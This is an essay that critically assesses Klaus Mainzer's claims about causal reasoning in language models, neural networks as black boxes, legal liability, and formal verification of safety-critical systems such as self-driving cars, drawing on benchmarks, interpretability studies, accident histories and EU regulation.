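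Repeating causal facts is no disgrace, as most people know that smoking causes cancer only because somebody told them. The objection matters if models cannot do anything else, so a fair test has to make recall useless. Two tests by Jin and colleagues tried to do this:

- *CLadder* (2023) has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. Each describes a small causal graph in words and supplies some probabilities, and a program calculates the right answer. Some of the stories use made-up words. GPT-4 got 62% right, where guessing would give about 50%. It reached 70% when the researchers had it first identify the graph and the type of question, then find the formula, then calculate.
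- *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2024) is harder. The model learns which of up to six quantities, named only by letters, correlate with or are independent of each other, and must say whether a certain causal claim follows. Seventeen models did little better than chance. Additional training on such problems raised the scores a great deal, but they fell again when the researchers renamed the quantities or reworded the questions.

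The second result is what the parrot theory predicts, and in 2024 it was good evidence for Mainzer. It stopped being good evidence the next year. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave the same problems to *reasoning models*, which are trained to write out many intermediate steps before they answer. These did much better than earlier models, and dividing the task into stages nearly tripled scores compared with the conventional approach.

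In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us? Even Better?*, Dettki and colleagues (2025) compared four models with people on cases like the rain and the sprinkler. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus correctly rated one cause as less likely when told that the other had occurred, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not. All four models, like the human subjects, tended to treat the two causes as connected when they were not.

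All these scores come from models that are now well out of date, so they probably understate what current models can do. It would be strange if a system that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis could not follow the PC algorithm for six variables. Still, the tests measure whether a model can draw conclusions from neatly presented causal information, which is mostly what Mainzer calls causal reasoning. Causal learning also involves deciding which quantities to measure and which experiments to run, and a list of questions with fixed answers cannot test that.

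### A theorem about agents that adapt

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that can adapt its decisions when somebody intervenes on its surroundings. They proved that if the agent chooses nearly optimally under a wide enough range of interventions, it must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings. The model is more accurate when the agent's errors are smaller, and it is exact if the agent always chooses optimally.

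The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. In the invented drug example, giving everybody the drug leads 50% of patients to improve if the stage of the tumour is a confounder, and 68% if it is a mediator. Suppose the hospital treats everybody and the agent has to bet on whether a given patient will improve. A second intervention then rules out improvement for a randomly chosen share s of the patients, and the agent is told how large s is.

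An agent that assumes the stage is a mediator puts the chance of improvement at 0.68 × (1 − s), so it should bet on improvement until s reaches about 26%. An agent that assumes the stage is a confounder puts the chance at 0.5 × (1 − s), so it should bet against improvement as soon as s is above zero. The value of s at which the agent changes its bet therefore shows its estimate of P(y|do(x)). The answers to enough questions of this kind, with other interventions, determine the whole graph.

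The theorem partly supports Mainzer, because it confirms that nothing can cope with changing conditions without causal knowledge. But he treats causal learning as something that engineers must add to statistical learning, and the theorem does not imply this. It applies however an agent acquired its abilities, so if ordinary training ever produces a system that adapts well enough, that system has learned a causal model. The theorem does not show whether today's models adapt that well, which remains an open question. It also covers only decisions that do not affect the quantities their success depends on. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) covers agents that do change their surroundings, and proves that one able to reach a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned to predict the effects of its actions.

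### Why language models are not passive observers

A model trained on text can learn the effects of interventions because much of that text reports them. Pearl showed that observations alone do not determine these effects, but his result does not apply to text in which people have recorded what happened when they intervened. For example, a medical journal may state that doctors assigned a drug at random and that 40% of patients improved with it and 40% without. This sentence contains P(y|do(x)), and a model can learn it without doing the experiment, as most doctors who read the journal do.

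Training by trial and error departs even further from passive observation. Mainzer mentions that developers improve chatbots by reinforcement learning, though he describes this as comparing their output with sample texts. Developers now also let models attempt tasks and reward them for succeeding, for example when a program passes its tests. A model that changes one line, runs the program and looks at the result intervenes in Pearl's sense. Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that even agents trained only to imitate recordings of another agent's experiments could afterwards run their own experiments to work out causal structures they had not seen before.

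Running experiments helps a model much more in some fields than in others. A model can test a program by running it a thousand times, but it can't test treatments on a patient that way. In medicine it mostly depends on published work, including many studies with confounders that nobody noticed, so Mainzer's worry is still reasonable for tumours.

### What Mainzer could reply

He could say that success does not show understanding. In the summary of the 2025 chapter he writes that chatbots lack logical and causal "justification and understanding". The Riemann proof gives him some support, because for now mathematicians know that the theorem is true but don't really know why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty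 of slop". The 22 November draft of Rubinstein's guide to the proof is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

But this is a lack of understanding in people, and it may not last, since a version of the proof with only 76,000 lines appeared within five days. As for the machine's understanding, the editors of the 2025 volume follow Searle and regard AI as a successful simulation of mental abilities it does not have. Mainzer cannot easily agree with them, because his own definition of intelligence concerns only performance. A proof is also a logical justification whether or not its author understands it.

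His better reply is that these successes belong to hybrid AI, the combination of learning with logic that he and Kahle ranked highest in 2022. This reply has considerable merit. On the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lance Fortnow describes the role of the proof assistant Lean in September's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. OpenAI stated its results fully in Lean, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on the problem separately, held back one of his own results because Lean had not finished checking it. Anthropic took the same precaution in August with a smaller result related to the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude found after failing to prove the hypothesis itself. In 2019, well before it was common practice, Mainzer recommended combining machine learning with proof assistants, and he deserves credit for it.

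However, the combination does not support Mainzer's view of its machine-learning half. Lean rejects invalid steps, but the ideas for the proof came from Alpöge and from a network that, on Mainzer's account, can only guess and associate.

In their 2022 preface, Mainzer and Kahle drew a warning from Dreyfus, noting with some amusement that he gave a later edition of his book the title *What Computers Still Can't Do*. They doubted that AI would ever find solutions as mathematicians do, because mathematicians use so much background knowledge, but said that this could not be ruled out in principle. In the 2025 chapter Mainzer dropped this caution and wrote that ChatGPT cannot do mathematics "at all". That was exaggerated but partly true of ChatGPT in early 2023. As a claim about the limits of systems that learn from data, it was proved wrong sooner than Dreyfus's claims were.

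## Black boxes, responsibility and proof in safety-critical systems

Mainzer's case for safeguards holds even if chatbots are good at mathematics. A network that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis might still brake a car too late, and its engineers might be unable to explain why. He calls large networks black boxes because of this problem.

### The black-box argument

In the 2025 chapter, Mainzer argues roughly as follows:

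1. Statistical physics can describe how a large neural network behaves as a whole, for instance whether it settles into a stable state.
2. The individual parameters may be so numerous that nobody can find local causes, meaning the particular elements responsible for a particular output.
3. Questions of responsibility turn on causes.
4. The network therefore remains a black box, and in Rust and Mainzer he concludes that nobody can settle the legal and ethical questions after an accident.

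The comparison with physics is only partly apt. A physicist can calculate the pressure of a gas without knowing where any molecule is, and has no way to find out. But a computer stores every weight in a network exactly, and engineers can rerun the same input as often as they like, changing one internal signal at a time. They already have a complete causal account of each output, but it consists of billions of multiplications and additions, and they lack an account short enough for a person to understand.

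Interpretability research tries to explain how a model produces its output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found a pattern of internal activity that represented Texas as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In another case, the model read a description of a pregnant patient and suggested a further symptom to ask about. The researchers found a pattern for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When they suppressed it, the model suggested a different symptom.

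These experiments are interventions, in Pearl's sense, inside the network. They show that researchers can sometimes find local causes, which contradicts Mainzer's second premise as a general claim. They also support his view that causal methods are the way to understand such systems.

However, the method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even short prompts took hours of work. Asking the model for its reasons is no substitute for this analysis. When the model added 36 and 59, it estimated the rough size of the sum and worked out the last digit separately, but when asked, it described carrying the one. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was moving from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to more modest, practical goals. Large networks are still mostly black boxes, though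 less so than when Mainzer first made the argument.

### Responsibility without an explanation

The premise about responsibility is weaker. Under the German Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a car is *strictly liable* for injuries that arise from its operation, which means that, with few exceptions, the keeper has to pay even if nobody was at fault. The victim has to show that the car caused the injury, but not what went wrong inside the car. For self-driving cars, the Act raises the ceiling on compensation for deaths and injuries from €5 million to €10 million.

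The EU's 2024 directive on product liability, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Victims normally have to prove that a product was defective. But if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult and a defect is likely, the court must presume that there was one. The legislators evidently expected black boxes and shifted the burden of proof to deal with them.

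Strict liability settles who pays, but Mainzer means more than that by responsibility. A criminal court generally has to establish fault, and a manufacturer has to know what to repair. The causes they need to find may not be in the model's weights. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her path at each change. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

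The investigators could work all of this out from a recording of what the system had detected and decided and from knowledge of its design, without tracing it through individual weights. A single network that turned camera images directly into steering commands would have fewer intermediate decisions to record, so Mainzer's worry would apply more strongly.

### Testing and proof

Mainzer objects that testing reveals only the errors it happens to trigger, a point the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra also made around 1970. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many to test. In Munich, Mainzer complained that many users settle for spot checks to save time and money.

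Testing can still show how often a system fails. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a fatal accident to show that they are safer than American drivers, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the death rate per mile is r, the chance of no deaths in n miles is about e^(−rn). This falls below 5% once rn exceeds 3, which takes about 275 million miles at the American rate.

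In 2016 this seemed out of reach, but fleets are now approaching such distances. By September 2025 Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver, and the company reported roughly 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have in the same areas. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so comparing them takes fewer miles. This is good evidence of safety, and it comes from the kind of statistics that Mainzer considers insufficient. But it applies only to the roads and software it came from. A new city or a large software update changes the distribution, as the hospital's decision to treat everybody did in the earlier example.

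Mainzer wants a stronger guarantee. He calls a program *certified* if someone can verify that it follows a given specification, an exact statement of what it has to do. Suppose the specification for a radiotherapy program is that it never delivers more than a maximum dose m, whatever dose d is requested. The program delivers d if d is at most m, and otherwise delivers m. In the first case the delivered dose is within the limit because d is at most m, and in the second it equals the limit. These two cases cover every possible request, so the proof doesn't require testing any of them.

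A proof assistant checks such arguments mechanically. Mainzer's slides describe one called Coq, which its developers have since renamed Rocq. The user writes the program and its specification in one formal language and then builds the proof, partly with automatic help. Coq treats a statement as a type, like the type "whole number", and a proof as a program of that type, so it can check a proof the way a compiler checks whether a program uses numbers where it should. A small core, the kernel, does the final check, so an error elsewhere in Coq cannot get a false proof accepted. Coq can then translate the verified program into an ordinary programming language such as Haskell.

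Mainzer's main example is a switch that sends data from four inputs to four outputs and decides which request goes first when two conflict. The Coq proof describes the circuit twice, once by its parts and once by its expected behaviour, and shows that both descriptions always produce the same output. It does this for three modules separately and then for the modules connected. Mainzer argues that digital neural networks are equivalent to automata of the same general kind, so Coq could in principle verify them too. He is correct in principle, but the switch proof needs a description of the expected behaviour, and no such description exists for a network that recognises pedestrians.

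### The three accidents

Mainzer cites three disasters to show what happens without verification. None involved machine learning, so they are evidence about software in general, and some support his remedy much more strongly than others.

- **Therac-25.** Between 1985 and 1987 this radiotherapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, and several died. One fault appeared only when an operator corrected an entry very quickly, and another when a counter overflowed and the program skipped a safety check. The manufacturer had also removed hardware locks that protected patients on an earlier model. This is Mainzer's best example. The rule that the machine must never fire the strong beam without the proper equipment in place is easy to state, and ordinary testing easily misses faults that depend on timing.
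- **Ariane 5.** The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight in June 1996. Its guidance software, which engineers had taken over from Ariane 4, tried to store a number too large for the 16 bits available. The number stayed small enough on Ariane 4's path but not on Ariane 5's. The inquiry board blamed errors of "specification and design". A proof based on the old rocket's flight path would have succeeded, and the new rocket would still have crashed. The board also found that a realistic ground test could have exposed the fault.
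- **Boeing 737 Max.** Two crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. A control system repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The software largely did what Boeing had specified. The mistakes were to let it depend on one sensor and to assume that pilots would react correctly within seconds.

In his Munich talk, Mainzer attributed the second Boeing crash partly to software errors. This is understandable, since the crash had happened only two months earlier and investigators had not finished their work. But formal verification would have helped only if somebody had first written a better specification, for example one requiring that no single faulty sensor can cause a dive.

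### The self-driving car

Mainzer's proposal for self-driving cars combines causal learning with proof. A recorder stores the car's behaviour, and a learning algorithm derives from these records a causal model, which he writes as a set of functions f₁, …, fₖ. Experts translate the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into logical formulas φ₁, …, φₙ. A proof assistant then checks whether the model implies all the rules:

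(f₁, …, fₖ) ⊨ φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ.

The translation is difficult because the convention tells drivers to keep enough distance to avoid a collision if the car in front suddenly brakes, but does not define how much that is. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff point this out in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, then supply a definition and prove it correct. In a simple case, both cars travel at 30 metres per second. The front car brakes at 6 m/s² and stops after 30²/12 = 75 metres. The car behind takes a second to react and brakes at only 5 m/s², so it needs 30 + 30²/10 = 120 metres to stop. The safe distance is the difference, 45 metres. If the rear car has better brakes, the two may collide before either stops, so the calculation needs further cases.

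The bigger problem with the scheme is that the proof is about the learned model, while a neural network drives the car. The proof applies to the car only if the model matches the network in every situation that matters, and the evidence for this match is a set of recordings. Suppose the two agreed in a million independent situations. By the calculation used for the death rate, engineers could be 95% confident that the model and the network disagree in fewer than about three situations per million. The conclusion about the car is therefore statistical, and the rare situations missing from the recordings are likely to be the dangerous ones. Learning the model from interventions, such as simulated obstacles, would help but would not guarantee a match.

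One way around this is to put a verified checker between the network and the brakes. Rizaldi and Immler (2020), who published the machine-checked proofs under the same title, intend their checker partly for testing planned paths while the car is driving. If the network proposes a path that comes too close to the car in front, a simpler program can reject it and brake. The guarantee then holds whatever the network does, provided the sensors correctly measure the other car's position and speed. Another way is to verify the part of the car that makes decisions. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* describes this for a planner from a joint project of Bosch and Volkswagen's software company Cariad. A program checks the planner against the possible behaviour of surrounding cars on a motorway.

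A formal traffic rule is also useful after an accident. A court could use a recording of distances and speeds to check whether the car broke the rule, without understanding the network. This may be the most valuable part of Mainzer's scheme, and it does not depend on his premise that responsibility requires opening the black box.

### Missing specifications and large networks

The computer scientist Martin Leucker raises a more basic objection in *Formal verification of neural networks* (2020). He argues that machine learning is popular because it handles tasks that have no formal specification. If engineers could define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, they could write the program directly and would hardly need a network. Verification shows that a system meets its specification, but the open question for a network is usually whether it is the right system at all. Leucker still wants people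 to formalise at least some of their informal requirements, and he presents a technique for checking certain properties of one kind of network.

"Drive safely" is hard to specify completely. There is a formula for keeping a distance, but much of driving depends on judgements, such as whether a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. It can still be worth proving that a system meets a partial specification. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of experimental neural networks for avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. One property was that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds. Each network had five inputs and 300 internal units.

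Size is the other limitation. Suppose two units in a network both copy an input x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the first unit minus the second. The output is always 0, but a simple verification method that records only the range of each unit, 0 to 1, can conclude only that the output lies between −1 and 1. It therefore cannot prove that the output never exceeds 0.5. It can prove this if it splits the range of x in half and checks each half separately. But halving the ranges of 20 inputs gives about a million cases, and a camera image has far more than 20 inputs.

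Better methods keep track of how units depend on each other and split ranges only where necessary. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, which the program α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. For image classifiers, the typical task is to prove that small changes to a particular picture leave the answer the same. Such a proof does not cover pictures that differ a lot from the original. The competition has included an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the largest language models have thousands of times as many. Nobody has verified that such a language model is safe in general, and it is unclear how to state the theorem.

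### The cost of proofs

Mainzer admitted in Munich that combining causal learning with certified programs might seem laborious and ambitious to practitioners. That was a fair description. When Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified seL4, the core of an operating system, in 2009, the proof for about 8,700 lines of code took about 20 person-years, though nearly half of that went into reusable tools.

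AI has considerably weakened this objection. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis in Lean should also be able to prove a good deal about ordinary software, so companies could verify much more of the conventional code in cars and medical devices than they could afford to in 2019. In this respect, Mainzer's proposal looks more realistic now than when he made it.

Easier proofs still do not help when the specification is wrong or missing. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could compare the theorem with a statement they had agreed on long before. An AI model can draft a specification for a car, but people still have to decide whether it describes what they want, and an outdated assumption can easily survive, as one did in Ariane 5. As proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of the remaining risk lies in specifications and sensors.

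### Standards and European law

In June 2020, Mainzer wrote in *Künstliche Intelligenz* that AI tools must be certified like all other technical tools if people are to trust them. He was then helping to prepare standards for such certification. *Setting the course for the AI roadmap*, from Germany's standards institute DIN, lists him in the steering group, alongside representatives of ministries, IBM, Bosch and Siemens. DIN produced the roadmap with DKE, its counterpart for electrical engineering, and about 300 experts, and they presented it on 30 November 2020. According to AWV's *Premiere der Normungsroadmap KI auf dem Digital-Gipfel 2020 der Bundesregierung* (2020), the roadmap's topics included ethics, certification, mobility and medicine. A second edition followed in December 2022.

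"Certified" has a different meaning here than in Mainzer's slides. A certificate of conformity records that an assessor found a product to meet a standard, and the assessor may rely on tests and documents. DIN's list of follow-up projects to the roadmap includes standards on explainability, on measuring the uncertainty of machine learning and on tools for testing AI. These address problems that Mainzer raised, but they fall far short of requiring a proof in Coq.

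The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, is similar. It requires risk management, testing, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems, but imposes no general duty to provide formal proofs or causal models. It leaves most requirements for cars and aircraft to separate legislation. Ziegler-Kiefer (2025) notes in *Trusted AI* that breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Mainzer supports European rules for AI but warns against overregulation.

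The high-risk rules are not yet in effect. In June 2026 the EU approved amendments that postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duties remain largely the same, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo shares Mainzer's concern about overregulation and thinks the amendments do little to address it. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only give the EU more time.

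Mainzer holds that people who understand this kind of AI need not fear it. That is reasonable if they fear a machine with a will of its own, since knowing how training works makes chatbots less mysterious. It is less reassuring about malfunctions. According to the publisher's description of Mainzer's English book, "nobody knows exactly what is going on" inside large networks. Understanding how they learn in general is not enough to predict when a particular one will fail.
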